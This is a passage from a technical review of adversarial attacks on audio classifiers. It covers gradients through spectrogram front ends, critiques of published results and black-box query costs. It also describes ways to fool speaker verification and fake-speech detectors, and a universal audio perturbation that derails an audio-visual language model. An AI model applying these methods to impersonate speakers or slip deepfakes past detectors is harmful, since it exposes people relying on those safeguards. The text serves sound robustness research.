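Here hₙ is the window's weight at sample n, ωₖ is the k-th frequency, aₖ is the mel filter's weight at that frequency, and η (eta) is the small constant added before the logarithm. The band's mean and standard deviation over the training data are μ and σ. Rₖ and Iₖ together determine the magnitude |Xₖ| = √Pₖ and the phase φₖ, or where in its cycle the tone starts.

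The chain rule multiplies these slopes and adds up the frequencies that the filter covers:

∂F/∂xₙ = (1/σ) · 1/(M + η) · Σₖ aₖ · 2|Xₖ| · hₙ · cos(ωₖn + φₖ)

Suppose a filter covers one frequency with a weight of 1, the magnitude there is 0.01, σ is 2 and η is negligible. M is then 0.0001. For a sample where the window and the cosine both equal 1, the slope of F with respect to the sample is 0.5 × 10,000 × 0.02 = 100. If the slope of the loss with respect to F is 0.5, this cell contributes 50 to the slope of the loss with respect to the sample, so raising the sample by 0.001 raises the loss by about 0.05 through this cell. Back-propagation adds up these contributions from every cell whose window contains the sample.

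The cosine in the formula has the same frequency and phase as the tone already in the clip. The attacker raises a cell by adding a little more of that tone and lowers it by adding the same tone with its sign flipped. An attacker who changes the waveform therefore never has to choose a phase, because the gradient already contains it.

Prinz and Flexer built their front end this way. It uses windows of 2,048 samples and starts a new one every 512, so most samples affect four columns of the spectrogram. It pools the power into 100 mel bands between 40 Hz and 8 kHz, converts it to decibels and normalises each band. They wrote these steps with torchaudio, a library that computes the gradients automatically, so they could run all their attacks on the waveform.

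The gradient is zero at any step that rounds its input, because the rounded value is constant between jumps. It is also zero in silence if a front end replaces every M below some floor with the floor. Adding a constant instead, as in the table, avoids this except where the power is exactly zero.

### Why quiet parts are so sensitive

If a filter covers one frequency and η is negligible, the slope of the log power with respect to the magnitude |X| is 2/|X|. The slope is 2,000 at a magnitude of 0.001, as in the earlier FGSM example, but only 20 at 0.1. The same small change in magnitude therefore has about 100 times the effect in a cell that is 40 dB quieter. This is because the change in the logarithm depends on the relative change in magnitude. Adding 0.0001 to a magnitude of 0.001 is a 10% increase and raises the feature by 0.19, while adding it to 0.1 raises the feature by only 0.002.

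The constant η limits this effect by changing the slope to 2|X|/(|X|² + η), which is highest at |X| = √η and falls towards zero as |X| decreases further. If η is 0.000001, the slope at a magnitude of 0.001 is 1,000 instead of 2,000, and at 0.0001 it is about 200 instead of 20,000.

The mel filters also limit this sensitivity, because it is high only when the whole band is quiet. If a filter gives equal weight to two frequencies with magnitudes of 0.001 and 0.1, M is about 0.01, and the slope for the quieter frequency is only 0.2. Pauses and empty frequency ranges are therefore more sensitive than the narrow gaps between the tones of a loud chord.

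Perturbations show up in parts of the spectrogram where the original audio has little energy. *On the Detection of Adaptive Adversarial Attacks in Speaker Verification Systems* (2022) shows an example in which the perturbation spreads evenly over time and frequency, much like white noise, and adds energy to the background. *Leveraging Domain Features for Detecting Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Speech Recognition* (2022) points out that speech has little energy at high frequencies, so perturbations are relatively more prominent there.

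The logarithm may be responsible, but that is only an inference. Attacks such as FGSM produce noise at a steady level, which is most noticeable in silence whatever the front end. Kereliuk and colleagues also found that their attack changed mainly the high frequencies, although their networks took magnitudes without a logarithm as input. Their systems did divide the magnitude at each frequency by its standard deviation, which is usually small where music has little energy, so this normalisation may have had an effect similar to the logarithm's.

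### Spectrograms that no recording has

An attack on the spectrogram can change each cell separately, but changing the recording generally affects more than one column, because the windows overlap. Kereliuk and colleagues used windows of 1,024 samples and started a new one every 512. Suppose an attack sets one column to zero and leaves its neighbours unchanged. All the audio in that column's window would have to be silent, but half of it also belongs to the previous window and half to the next one. Those columns would have to change as well, so in general no recording matches the altered spectrogram.

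*Robustness of Neural Architectures for Audio Event Detection* (2022) describes an FGSM attack on log-mel spectrograms that created scattered cells with a value of zero. Because the windows and filters overlap, it is doubtful that any real recording has exactly such a spectrogram.

The attacker also needs phases to produce a waveform, because a spectrogram keeps only magnitudes and so doesn't determine the waveform by itself. For example, multiplying every sample of a clip by −1 leaves the spectrogram unchanged and sounds the same to most listeners, yet the difference between the two clips has twice the clip's amplitude, which gives an SNR of −6 dB.

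To turn an altered spectrogram back into audio, the attacker can reuse the original clip's phases or estimate new ones, usually with the Griffin-Lim algorithm, which alternates between waveform and spectrogram until the two roughly agree. *Multi-Discriminator Sobolev Defense-GAN Against Adversarial Attacks for End-to-End Speech Systems* (2021) reports that estimated phases usually add audible noise. A mel spectrogram also loses detail by pooling frequencies, so the attacker must estimate the magnitudes too. *WaveGuard* (2021), a paper on protecting speech recognition, found that rebuilding audio from mel spectrograms distorted it enough to change its mel features.

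*From Environmental Sound Representation to Robustness of 2D CNN Models* (2022) states that rebuilding audio from an adversarial spectrogram poses no technical difficulty, because many simple methods exist. That is nearly true for an unpooled spectrogram when the attacker has the original phases, but much too optimistic for a mel spectrogram.

An attacker who alters the spectrogram without converting it back to audio needs a way to insert it between the front end and the network. Few real systems would allow this, because an outsider can usually supply only a recording. Someone who can write to the system's memory could probably change the predicted label directly.

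### The same ε in different units

An ε on spectrogram cells limits something quite different from an ε on samples. This table shows what a limit of 0.01 means in three cases. For the spectrograms, it assumes that a recording with the altered magnitudes and the original phases exists:

| What ε = 0.01 limits | Largest change in amplitude | Level of the perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Each sample, from −1 to 1 | 0.01 everywhere | 20 dB below a clip with an RMS level of 0.1 |
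| Natural logarithm of each cell's power | 0.5% of the cell's amplitude | 46 dB below the cell |
| Power in decibels, normalised with σ = 20 dB | 2.3% of the cell's amplitude | 33 dB below the cell |

Limiting the change in log power also makes the perturbation follow the clip's loudness, so the perturbation is quiet in quiet passages. Limiting the change in each sample does not ensure this.

*LCANets++* (Dibbo, Moore and colleagues, 2023) attacked networks that recognise three spoken words from MFCCs, a compact summary of the log-mel spectrogram. FGSM with an ε of 0.03 reduced an ordinary small network's accuracy from 86.6% to 1.7%. On waveform samples, an ε of 0.03 would allow noise only about 10 dB below a clip with an RMS level of 0.1. On MFCCs, the same ε could correspond to much louder or quieter noise, and the paper reports no SNR for these attacks.

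A network that withstands a small ε on its spectrogram may still be vulnerable to changes in the waveform. If a spectrogram cell has a magnitude of 0.001, adding another 0.001 doubles it and raises its log power by 1.4. That is 14 times the ε of 0.1 used in *Robustness of Neural Architectures for Audio Event Detection*, so the paper's tests don't cover this quiet change to the sound.

Attacks on spectrograms are still useful for training, where nobody has to hear the result. Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, ran PGD on the spectrograms of bird recordings, partly to improve their networks' performance under new recording conditions. *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation* (2026) trains a fake-speech detector by changing the log-mel input of Whisper, a speech network. An earlier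 method, F-SAT, alters an unpooled spectrogram and rebuilds the waveform, from which the features must be computed again. The 2026 method skips both steps by changing Whisper's input directly.

### Kereliuk and colleagues: keeping each step valid

Kereliuk and colleagues dealt with the validity problem in 2015 by correcting the spectrogram after every gradient step. Their genre classifiers read magnitude spectra with 513 frequencies per window. The attack chooses a target genre and repeats four steps:

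1. Change the magnitudes along the gradient to make the target genre more likely, and set any negative magnitude to zero.
2. Attach the original clip's phases, turn the result into a waveform, and compute that waveform's spectrogram. This is a single pass of the Griffin-Lim method.
3. If the SNR is below the limit, mix in enough of the original spectrogram to restore it.
4. Stop when the network's average confidence in the target reaches 0.9, or after 100 rounds.

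The printed algorithm adds the gradient of the target's loss, but reducing that loss requires subtracting it, so the sign is worth checking before copying the formula.

They tested the attack on GTZAN, which has 1,000 clips in ten genres, and on the Latin Music Database, which has 3,229 tracks in ten genres. In both datasets, they kept all of an artist's recordings in the same part of the data, so a system couldn't score well just by recognising artists. In the main experiment, they chose each clip's target at random from all ten genres. About a tenth of the targets were the correct genre, so a perfect attack would have left an accuracy of about 0.10.

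Prinz and Flexer report that the attack reduced accuracy on GTZAN from 0.49 to 0.117, about the level of guessing, at an average SNR of 23.0 dB. A random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, chose the genre from the network's internal values. The attack worked even though it used gradients only from the network, not the forest.

The system for the Latin Music Database was a convolutional network that processed 2.35 seconds of audio at a time. The attack reduced its accuracy from 0.63 to 0.41, at an average SNR of 15.78 dB. Lowering the required confidence to 0.5 and practically removing the SNR limit reduced accuracy to 0.28, at 11.15 dB.

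In a further test, the attack made the GTZAN network assign each of ten pieces of music to every genre, failing in only one case. The average SNR was 34.5 dB when the network had to be at least 50% confident and 26.8 dB when it had to be at least 90% confident. All these SNRs were calculated from spectra, not samples.

Kereliuk and colleagues also trained new networks on adversarial examples and attacked them again, this time aiming only for wrong labels:

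| Network, Latin Music Database | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Average SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.63 | 0.03 | 37.8 dB |
| Fully connected, trained on attacked clips | 0.55 | 0.06 | 36.5 dB |
| Convolutional | 0.63 | 0.21 | 9.62 dB |
| Convolutional, trained on attacked clips | 0.56 | 0.21 | 9.74 dB |

Adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy by seven or eight percentage points and gave almost no protection. Kereliuk and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples are packed too densely for training on a few of them to help. A simpler explanation is that the training examples were weak. The full attack was too slow to use during training, so they took a single gradient step towards a random label and skipped the correction that keeps spectrograms valid. They then tested the networks with the full attack. Their result is good evidence against this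 single-step version of adversarial training, but little evidence about stronger versions.

They also concluded that convolutional networks are more robust. The much lower SNRs support this, but the accuracy of 0.21 does not. The SNR limit in this test was −300 dB, which allows a perturbation a million billion times as large as the music. That is enough to replace the clip entirely, so the search must have got stuck or run out of steps on the 21% of clips still classified correctly.

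### Koerich and colleagues: rebuilding the audio afterwards

Koerich, Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Representation Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, attacked the spectrogram first and worried about the sound later. They divided the GTZAN clips into five-second segments and trained one network on spectrograms and another on the waveform. They ran FGSM and BIM on the spectrogram network, rebuilt the audio with the original phases, and played it to the waveform network, which the attack had never used. These are the accuracies when a majority vote over the segments decides each clip's genre:

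| Network and input | No attack | FGSM | BIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrogram network, unpooled spectrogram | 75.8% | 17.4% | 11.6% |
| Spectrogram network, mel spectrogram | 81.9% | 19.3% | 12.1% |
| Waveform network, rebuilt audio | 78.5% | 28.0% | 33.9% |

Without an attack, the rebuilt audio matched the original with an SNR above 90 dB, and the waveform network scored 77.7% on the original clips. The drops to 28.0% and 33.9% must therefore come from the perturbation, not the rebuilding.

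BIM did more harm to the spectrogram network, but FGSM did more harm to the waveform network. FGSM's perturbation was also louder, with an average SNR of 14.6 dB against 20.2 dB for BIM, which may explain the reversal. Koerich and colleagues report no test with random noise at the same SNRs, so it's unclear how much of the drop such noise would have caused. Dibbo and colleagues provide a rough comparison from spoken-word classification, where background noise at 15 dB lowered accuracy from 92.0% to 69.2% for a small network and from 97.0% to 84.7% for a larger one. Ordinary noise probably accounts for part of the fifty-point drop on music, but hardly all of it.

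Koerich and colleagues also never put the rebuilt audio back through the spectrogram network. Doing so would have shown directly whether the perturbation survives conversion from spectrogram to sound and back. Their test on the waveform network combines this question with whether a perturbation made for one network fools another.

The researchers did not test audio rebuilt from mel spectrograms, because even unattacked clips came out too noisy, with an SNR of only 8.7 dB compared with the original recordings. They report SNRs of 42.7 dB for FGSM and 44.2 dB for BIM on mel spectrograms, but warn that these are misleading. Both figures compare the perturbation with the rebuilt clip, so they leave out the distortion from the rebuilding. The attack was audible even with the original phases. Four listeners noticed differences in all the pairs, and most of them described the differences as a small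 background noise.

### Newer ways to get a playable recording

Bhattacharya, Krishnamurthy and Rattani (2026), in *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks*, propagate the gradient back through the whole front end and into an audio codec, which compresses sound into a shorter list of numbers and decodes that list into a waveform. They train a separate network, the generator, to alter the compressed numbers. The decoder turns the altered numbers into audio, which passes through a differentiable Fourier transform, mel filters and a logarithm to reach the classifier.

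During training, the gradient runs back along this path to the generator. The codec normally replaces its compressed values with the nearest entries from a fixed table, which would block the gradient. The attack therefore changes the values before that step. The decoder always outputs a waveform, so the attack can't produce a spectrogram that no waveform could have. Once trained, the generator needs only one forward pass per clip, which takes less than 7 milliseconds.

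On Speech Commands, the new attack reduced the accuracy of a spectrogram transformer from 98.4% to 3.4%. FGSM reduced it to 91.1%, PGD to 54.4% and the Carlini-Wagner attack to 22.4%. This comparison doesn't show that the new attack is stronger for a given amount of distortion. The new attack's limit applies to the codec's compressed numbers, while FGSM and PGD had an ε of 0.01. Bhattacharya and colleagues report neither SNRs nor listening tests. The PGD baseline also had only ten steps, each as large as ε, and the Carlini-Wagner attack had a fixed c and 50 steps.

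*Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) uses a similar idea against speech recognition. It alters acoustic features, then uses a vocoder to generate the waveform from them. Without the attack, the rebuilt speech had a word error rate of 6.6%, close to that of the original recordings, so the vocoder itself added few errors. In one example, the mel spectrograms of the original and attacked speech had a correlation of 0.97. A codec or vocoder can change every sample slightly even when the result sounds much the same, so neither an ε on samples nor an SNR reliably measures how noticeable these attacks are.

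## How close to zero does accuracy fall?

With no limit on the perturbation, an attacker can always bring accuracy to zero, so what matters is how far accuracy falls while the perturbation is still small. The full answer is a curve, which gives, for each ε, the share of clips that the classifier labels correctly and that no perturbation within ε can make it mislabel:

A(ε) = (number of clips with label(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε) / (number of clips)

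The condition includes δ = 0, so A(0) is ordinary accuracy, and clips that the classifier gets wrong without an attack never count as correct. The curve can't rise as the limit grows, because any perturbation within a limit of 0.001 is also within a limit of 0.01.

An attack gives only an upper bound on this curve. Suppose a classifier labels nine out of ten clips correctly. At some ε, FGSM fools four of the nine and PGD fools six, including three of FGSM's four. The FGSM result means that A(ε) is at most 50%, and the PGD result lowers that bound to 30%. Together the attacks fool seven clips, so A(ε) is at most 20%, and a better attack might fool the last two as well. If measured accuracy rises when ε increases, the search has become less effective. The lower accuracy measured at the smaller ε is still an upper bound at the larger ε, since the attacker could reuse the same perturbations.

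### What accuracy below chance shows

Loud noise also lowers accuracy, but usually not to zero. If noise hides everything that distinguishes one sound from another, the network's labels become guesses. With K equally common classes, these guesses are right 1/K of the time, whichever labels the network favours. If some classes are more common than others, accuracy lies between the share of the rarest class and the share of the most common one.

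To score well below chance, a network must still respond to the sound, but wrongly. An attack can cause this because it alters each recording to push the network away from the correct label, such as "gong" for a recording of a gong. Accuracy far below chance is therefore a sign of a directed attack, while accuracy near chance could also come from noise.

*A Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks against Speech Emotion Recognition Models* (Facchinetti, Simonetta and Ntalampiras, 2024) describes an early attack by Gong and Poellabauer that lowered accuracy only to about chance. The attack applied FGSM to the waveform with an ε of 0.015, and raised one emotion classifier's error rate from 16% to 48% and another's from 15% to 42.5%. There were two classes, and Facchinetti and colleagues treat 50% as the highest possible error rate. That limit holds for random noise when the classes are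 balanced, but an attack designed to cause errors can reach 100%.

### A few percent at an SNR of 40 dB

The best evidence that a quiet perturbation can bring accuracy close to zero comes from Prinz and Flexer. They trained an instrument classifier on 599 recordings and attacked it on 200 others. Before the attack, it labelled 83.5% of the 200 correctly. Always answering "gong", the most common label, would have scored 12.5%.

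The study compared FGSM, PGD, its adaptation of the Carlini-Wagner speech attack, and a multi-scale version of that adaptation. To make the altered clip sound like the original, the multi-scale version replaces the L2 size penalty with a comparison of spectrograms. It computes spectrograms of both clips at six window lengths, from 64 to 2,048 samples, and adds up the differences in magnitude and log magnitude.

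Prinz and Flexer didn't fix ε in advance. They tried many settings for each attack, with up to 500 steps per clip for the iterative ones, and kept the setting with the highest average SNR among those that fooled at least 150 clips. They then did the same for at least 180 clips. FGSM never fooled more than 179, so its second result is for 179:

| Attack | Accuracy, at least 150 clips fooled | Average SNR | Accuracy, at least 180 clips fooled | Average SNR |
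|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.250 | −7.7 dB | 0.130 | −24.8 dB |
| PGD | 0.171 | 40.1 dB | 0.026 | 16.5 dB |
| Adapted Carlini-Wagner speech attack | 0.201 | 44.2 dB | 0.094 | 43.0 dB |
| Multi-scale version | 0.167 | 43.8 dB | 0.024 | 39.5 dB |

In the multi-scale result, accuracy is far below chance even though the perturbation, at 39.5 dB, has about 1% of the clip's amplitude. White noise at a similar level, 42 dB, left accuracy at 0.79.

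FGSM's 0.130 is much less informative, because at −24.8 dB the perturbation has 17 times the amplitude of the clip. Prinz and Flexer describe the results as distorted and not meaningful. Labelling every clip "gong" would give almost the same accuracy, so the attack may have done little more than drown out the instrument. When they allowed FGSM and PGD larger perturbations, the network increasingly labelled clips "gong", "harmonica" or "hi-hat" whatever the instrument, which also suggests that it was partly classifying the noise.

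Noise alone would not lower accuracy to the 0.026 measured under PGD, but PGD's perturbation was audible. Its average SNR fell by 24 dB as the number of fooled clips rose from about 152 to 191, whereas the adapted speech attack fooled 27 more clips with a drop of little more than 1 dB. The settings may explain much of this difference. PGD starts from random noise with an RMS level of 0.58ε, while the adapted speech attack starts from silence. PGD at 16.5 dB needed a median of two steps, compared with 66 for the adapted speech attack. PGD with a smaller ε and more steps might well have fooled 180 clips at a higher SNR.

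With the two targeted attacks, an attacker can also choose the wrong label. Prinz and Flexer tried to make the network label every instrument as an accordion, one of the hardest targets in their earlier tests. The adapted speech attack failed on only four clips, all gongs or male singing, and the average SNR was 37.4 dB. The network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 0.44, compared with 0.93 on unaltered clips, as one would expect from an attack that stops as soon as the label changes.

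### How weak settings leave accuracy high

Bhattacharya and colleagues ran FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack on larger networks as baselines for their codec attack. They used a spectrogram transformer for spoken words, a convolutional network for city sounds and for acoustic scenes such as streets and parks, and a speaker verification network. These are the accuracies under untargeted attacks:

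| Task | Labels | No attack | FGSM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken words (Speech Commands) | 35 | 98.4% | 91.1% | 54.4% | 22.4% |
| City sounds (UrbanSound8K) | 10 | 86.2% | 48.5% | 43.1% | 4.7% |
| Acoustic scenes (TAU Urban Acoustic Scenes 2019) | 10 | 76.7% | 13.3% | 6.6% | 0.3% |
| Speaker verification (LibriSpeech) | Accept or reject | 99.7% | 90.7% | 0.4% | 0.03% |

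The spoken-word network looks fairly robust in the first row, probably because the attacks were weak. PGD's step size was as large as its ε of 0.01, so it may have moved back and forth without making progress. If it started from the original clip, the total change to each audio sample could only be −0.01, 0 or 0.01, so the attack could not make finer adjustments.

The second row supports the same conclusion. On city sounds, ten steps of PGD lowered accuracy by only five percentage points more than a single step of FGSM. Hummel and colleagues attacked a digit classifier with smaller steps, and their gain over FGSM was more than 20 points in cases where FGSM left accuracy between 28% and 60%. Classifying images of digits is a different problem, but a gain of five points is small enough to justify rerunning PGD with a smaller α.

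The Carlini-Wagner attack did better on every task, but its results don't belong on the same accuracy curve as PGD's because it had no ε bound. Its 50 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 could move a sample by about 0.5. Without an SNR, it is unclear whether its perturbations were quieter than PGD's or whether it did better just because they were louder. Its search was also short and used a fixed c, so the 22.4% accuracy on spoken words is likely to be too high as well.

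The same ε also allows relatively louder noise in a quiet recording, and background recordings of parks and streets are often quiet. That could be one reason FGSM left 91.1% accuracy on words but only 13.3% on scenes, though the scene classifier was also less accurate to begin with. Guessing would give 10%, so noise might account for most of the drop to 13.3%. It would not account for the 0.3% accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack (about 13 of 4,185 clips), which is far below chance.

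Targeted attacks were harder. PGD made the network output the chosen label for 12.6% of spoken words, 30.2% of city sounds and 77.3% of scenes. The Carlini-Wagner attack did so for 66.2% of words, 92.2% of city sounds and 96.7% of scenes. FGSM reached the target for 12.2% of city sounds and 14.7% of scenes, slightly above the 10% expected from random labels.

In speaker verification, untargeted PGD reduced accuracy to 0.4%, but targeted PGD got a voice accepted as a chosen speaker only 12.4% of the time. The untargeted attack presumably only had to stop a voice from matching its own speaker, which locks out a legitimate user but doesn't let an impostor in. The Carlini-Wagner attack impersonated the chosen speaker in 82.6% of cases, so PGD's low rate is due more to its settings than to the difficulty of impersonation.

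Bhattacharya and colleagues also report success rates, which they seem to calculate in two ways. On city sounds, PGD reduced accuracy from 86.22% to 43.06%, and the reported success rate of 50.06% is that drop divided by the original accuracy. On spoken words, the success rate of 45.65% is 100% minus the accuracy under attack, so it includes clips that were misclassified even without an attack.

### Fake-speech detectors

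*Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection*, the 2025 benchmark, covers 12 detectors and five datasets but doesn't tabulate accuracy. The benchmark gives the AUC, which measures how well a detector ranks real voices above fakes and is 0.5 for guessing. Six of the detectors read raw audio and six read spectrograms, and these are their average AUCs:

| Change to the audio | Raw-audio detectors | Spectrogram detectors |
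|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| FGSM | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| PGD | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| DeepFool | 0.55 | 0.37 |

On raw audio, PGD raised the equal error rate from 0.30 to 0.87. This is the error rate at the threshold where a detector makes the same proportion of mistakes on real and fake voices, so at 0.87 the result is close to a complete reversal, with most real voices labeled fake and most fake voices labeled real.

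An AUC below 0.5 is weaker evidence of a directed attack than an accuracy below chance. Two raw-audio detectors fell to AUCs of 0.29 and 0.24 under Gaussian noise, which involves no gradients. This could happen if the benchmark added noise only to the fakes and a detector scored noisy clips as more likely to be real. The choice of which clips to alter would then depend on the correct label, even though the noise itself was random.

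The AUC can also stay high when an attack succeeds. Suppose a detector scores real voices between 2 and 5 and fakes between −5 and −2, and classifies anything above 0 as real. If an attack raises every fake's score to 0.1, they all pass as real, but the AUC stays at 1 because every fake still scores below every real voice. The Carlini-Wagner attack and DeepFool both aim to stop just past the threshold, so their average AUCs of about 0.5 don't show that detectors withstand them.

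The size of the perturbations is hard to establish because the benchmark tested ε values from 0.001 to 0.2 for FGSM and from 0.003 to 0.06 for PGD, but doesn't state which values produced the averages. At the top of the FGSM range, the perturbation is 6 dB louder than a clip with an RMS level of 0.1. At the quietest FGSM setting, an ε of 0.001, the mean squared change to the samples can't exceed 0.000001, but the benchmark reports between 0.0017 and 0.0098. Either those figures use other units, or something besides the attack changed the audio.

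The spectrogram results need particular caution. On one dataset, ASVspoof 2024, each of the six detectors has the same AUC, to two decimal places, under all four attacks. Four different algorithms are unlikely to produce identical scores, so the table or the experiment probably contains an error. The benchmark supports the claim that PGD can reverse the decisions of raw-audio detectors, but it provides little evidence about how quiet the perturbation can be.

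### Why accuracy sometimes stops above zero

Facchinetti and colleagues attacked networks that recognise five emotions from log-mel spectrograms of acted speech in German, Italian and English. They report each attack at its most damaging setting, so the attacks had different limits. The last column gives the average change to a spectrogram cell, in standard deviations of the input:

| Attack | German | Italian | English | Average change per cell |
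|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 87.2% | 91.1% | 0 |
| FGSM | 10.9% | 7.0% | 14.6% | 0.20 to 1.07 |
| BIM | 6.7% | 7.6% | 5.9% | about 0.15 |
| DeepFool | 6.1% | 8.6% | 5.2% | 1.1 to 1.9 |
| Carlini-Wagner, L-infinity | 6.9% | 8.5% | 6.0% | 0.03 to 0.05 |
| Jacobian-based saliency map attack | 1.3% | 2.2% | 1.7% | 0.002 to 0.003 |

All of these accuracies are below 20%, the expected accuracy of guessing among five equally common emotions. The saliency map attack changes a few cells a lot and leaves the rest unchanged. Its average change is equivalent to moving at most about 100 of the 33,408 cells by one standard deviation.

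BIM, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack work differently and made changes of very different sizes, yet all three left accuracy between 5% and 9%. Raising ε didn't change the accuracy under BIM. Before the attacks, the network had misclassified 9.1% of the German clips, 12.8% of the Italian and 8.9% of the English, and these probably made up most of the clips it classified correctly afterwards. An attack that pushes each clip away from the predicted label, instead of the correct one, can turn a wrong answer into a right one. Such clips raise the measured accuracy but don't count towards A(ε), because the classifier fails on them at δ = 0. A(ε) could therefore be at or near zero.

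Prinz and Flexer mention the same effect, and their results show it. FGSM failed to change the label of 21 of the 200 clips, but an accuracy of 0.130 means that 26 were right after the attack. At least five must have been wrong before the attack and right after it, so A(ε) was at most 21/200, or 0.105. For the multi-scale attack, the same calculation lowers the figure from 0.024 to about 0.018.

In the emotion results, too, a larger ε didn't always make FGSM more effective. FGSM lowered accuracy most at an ε of 1.25 on German speech, 0.5 on Italian and 0.25 on English. Accuracy under the best possible attack can't rise as ε grows, so the cause is FGSM's single step, which works poorly over long distances.

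DeepFool's perturbations were on average 30 to 50 times larger than those of the Carlini-Wagner attack, although DeepFool is designed to find small ones. Its steps get longer as the gradient shrinks, so it may have greatly overshot where the gradient was nearly zero. Even the smaller changes are hard to translate into sound. If one standard deviation were 20 dB, BIM's ε of 0.25 would allow each spectrogram cell to change by up to 5 dB. The altered spectrogram also might not match any real recording.

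### One perturbation for every clip

The attacks so far compute a new perturbation for each clip. In *SOUNDBREAK*, Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) instead computed one ten-second perturbation and added it to the soundtrack of every video, repeating it for longer videos. They attacked models that use both picture and sound to answer written questions about a video, and changed only the sound.

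VideoLLaMA2, the main model tested, correctly answered 95.6% of multiple-choice questions from the AVQA dataset. Its audio encoder turns sound into numbers for the language model. An attack that made these numbers as different as possible from those for the original sound reduced accuracy to 11%. A second attack combined this goal with five others, such as drawing the model's attention to the audio, and reduced accuracy to 3.9%.

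These perturbations were large. Hussain and colleagues used limits between 0.3 and 1, where 1 is the maximum amplitude of a sample, and started from a recording of bells. They reported a scale-invariant SNR, which ignores differences in overall volume, of −1.8 dB for the encoder attack and −6.2 dB for the combined attack. The combined attack's perturbation therefore had about twice the amplitude of the original soundtrack.

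The perturbation's content clearly mattered, even if it had to be loud to work on so many clips at once. Another perturbation, designed to reduce the model's attention to the picture, was almost as loud as the encoder attack at −1.0 dB, but it flipped only 18.7% of the correct answers, compared with 89.1% for the encoder attack. The combined attack also worked poorly on questions about musical performances, where it flipped 13.8%.

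The same paper reports an extreme case of stopping an attack too early. One version of the attack simply lowers the probability of the correct answer. Trained on 20,000 examples, it flipped 1.9% of correct answers after 200,000 steps and 73.6% after 400,000. With 10,000 examples and 500,000 steps, it flipped 93.2%. The model would have seemed robust if the attack had stopped at 200,000 steps. The same attack flipped only 5.1% of answers from Qwen 2.5 Omni and 4.4% from Qwen 3 Omni, two other models of this kind. Without longer runs, those figures are weak evidence that these two models are any safer.

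### When accuracy gets close to zero

Iterative attacks that compute a separate perturbation for each clip and run for long enough normally reduce an undefended network's accuracy to a few percent or less. The main exceptions, on spoken words and city sounds, come from runs of 10 or 50 steps with doubtful settings. FGSM, which takes only one step, is not reliable. Across the instrument, emotion, word, sound, scene and speaker tasks, it left accuracy anywhere from 7% to 91%, and its best result on instruments required noise far louder than the music.

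There is less evidence that a very quiet perturbation is enough. Of the studies covered here, only Prinz and Flexer report both an accuracy near zero and a high SNR on the waveform, and they attacked one small network. An accuracy of 0.024 on 200 clips means that the network classified about five correctly, so a different sample from the same source could easily have given a figure anywhere from 1% to 6%. The larger networks reached even lower accuracies, but at unknown SNRs. The attacks on them were so crude that it would be surprising if perturbations as loud as the clip were needed, but the figures above don't rule this out.

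How low accuracy falls also depends heavily on the exact perturbation limit. In Prinz and Flexer's quietest setting for the adapted speech attack, the average SNR was 46.9 dB and only 52 of the 200 clips changed label. At 44.2 dB about 153 changed, and at 43.0 dB about 180. These averages come from separate settings and cover only the successful clips, so they show only roughly how accuracy falls as the perturbation grows. But they suggest that the fall is steep, because a perturbation with 1.6 times the amplitude changed the labels of more than three times as many clips. If two studies tested the same classifier with limits only 4 dB apart, one could report that it mostly withstands the attack and the other that it fails almost completely.

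## Why does access to the model matter so much?

The attacks that push accuracy close to zero depend on the classifier's own weights. An attacker without those weights has to send the classifier many altered clips, or compute the perturbation on a different network and hope it also works on the target. Either approach can succeed, but it usually takes more effort, fails more often or needs a louder perturbation.

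### What a gradient costs

An attacker who has the model's weights can compute how the loss changes with each audio sample in a single backward pass. They can also rerun the classifier on their own computer after every change to the audio, as often as they like and without the owner noticing. This lets them tailor the search to one network and one clip, and stop as soon as that network's label changes.

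The whole process takes from under a second to about a minute per clip. When Bhattacharya and colleagues timed the attacks on their networks for classifying words, sounds, scenes and speakers, FGSM took 0.08 to 1.9 seconds, ten steps of PGD took 1.2 to 6.6 seconds, and 50 steps of the Carlini-Wagner attack took 6 to 66 seconds.

An attacker who sees only the classifier's scores can estimate the same slopes by central differences. They raise one sample by a small amount h, lower it by the same amount, and compare the two losses:

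gᵢ ≈ (L(x + h·eᵢ, y) − L(x − h·eᵢ, y)) / 2h

Here eᵢ is a signal that equals 1 at sample i and 0 everywhere else. A ten-second clip at 32 kHz has 320,000 samples, so at two queries per sample, a single gradient takes 640,000 queries. At 10 milliseconds per query, one gradient would take nearly two hours and ten steps of PGD about 18 hours. Changing each sample in only one direction would halve the number of queries but give less accurate slopes.

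Even 640,000 queries may not be enough if the classifier's owner rounds the scores. If a slope is 3 and h is one step of a 16-bit file, the loss changes by about 0.0001 in each direction, which is too small to show in scores rounded to two decimal places. If the classifier returns only a label, the attacker has no loss to compare.

### Attacks that use fewer queries

Practical black-box attacks estimate the gradient without measuring the slope for every sample. One common approach is to query the model twice, once with a random signal added to the whole clip and once with the same signal subtracted from it. The difference between the two losses gives the slope in that direction. The attacker repeats this with m random signals, then adds the signals together, weighting each by its slope. For a clip with n samples, the cosine of the angle between this estimate and the true gradient is roughly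 √(m/(m + n)), where 1 would be a perfect match.

With 100 random signals, or 200 queries, the cosine between the estimated and exact gradients for the ten-second clip is about 0.018. A small step along the estimate then raises the loss 1.8% as much as a step of the same L2 length along the exact gradient. With 5,000 queries, the figure is 8.8%. The attacker makes up for the poor direction by taking more steps or using a louder perturbation.

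*Query-Efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples (superceded)* (2017) reports a targeted attack on Inception v3 that succeeded on 99.2% of photographs, with an average of 24,780 queries each. Central differences would need 536,406 queries to estimate a single gradient of that network, more than 21 times as many as the whole attack used on average.

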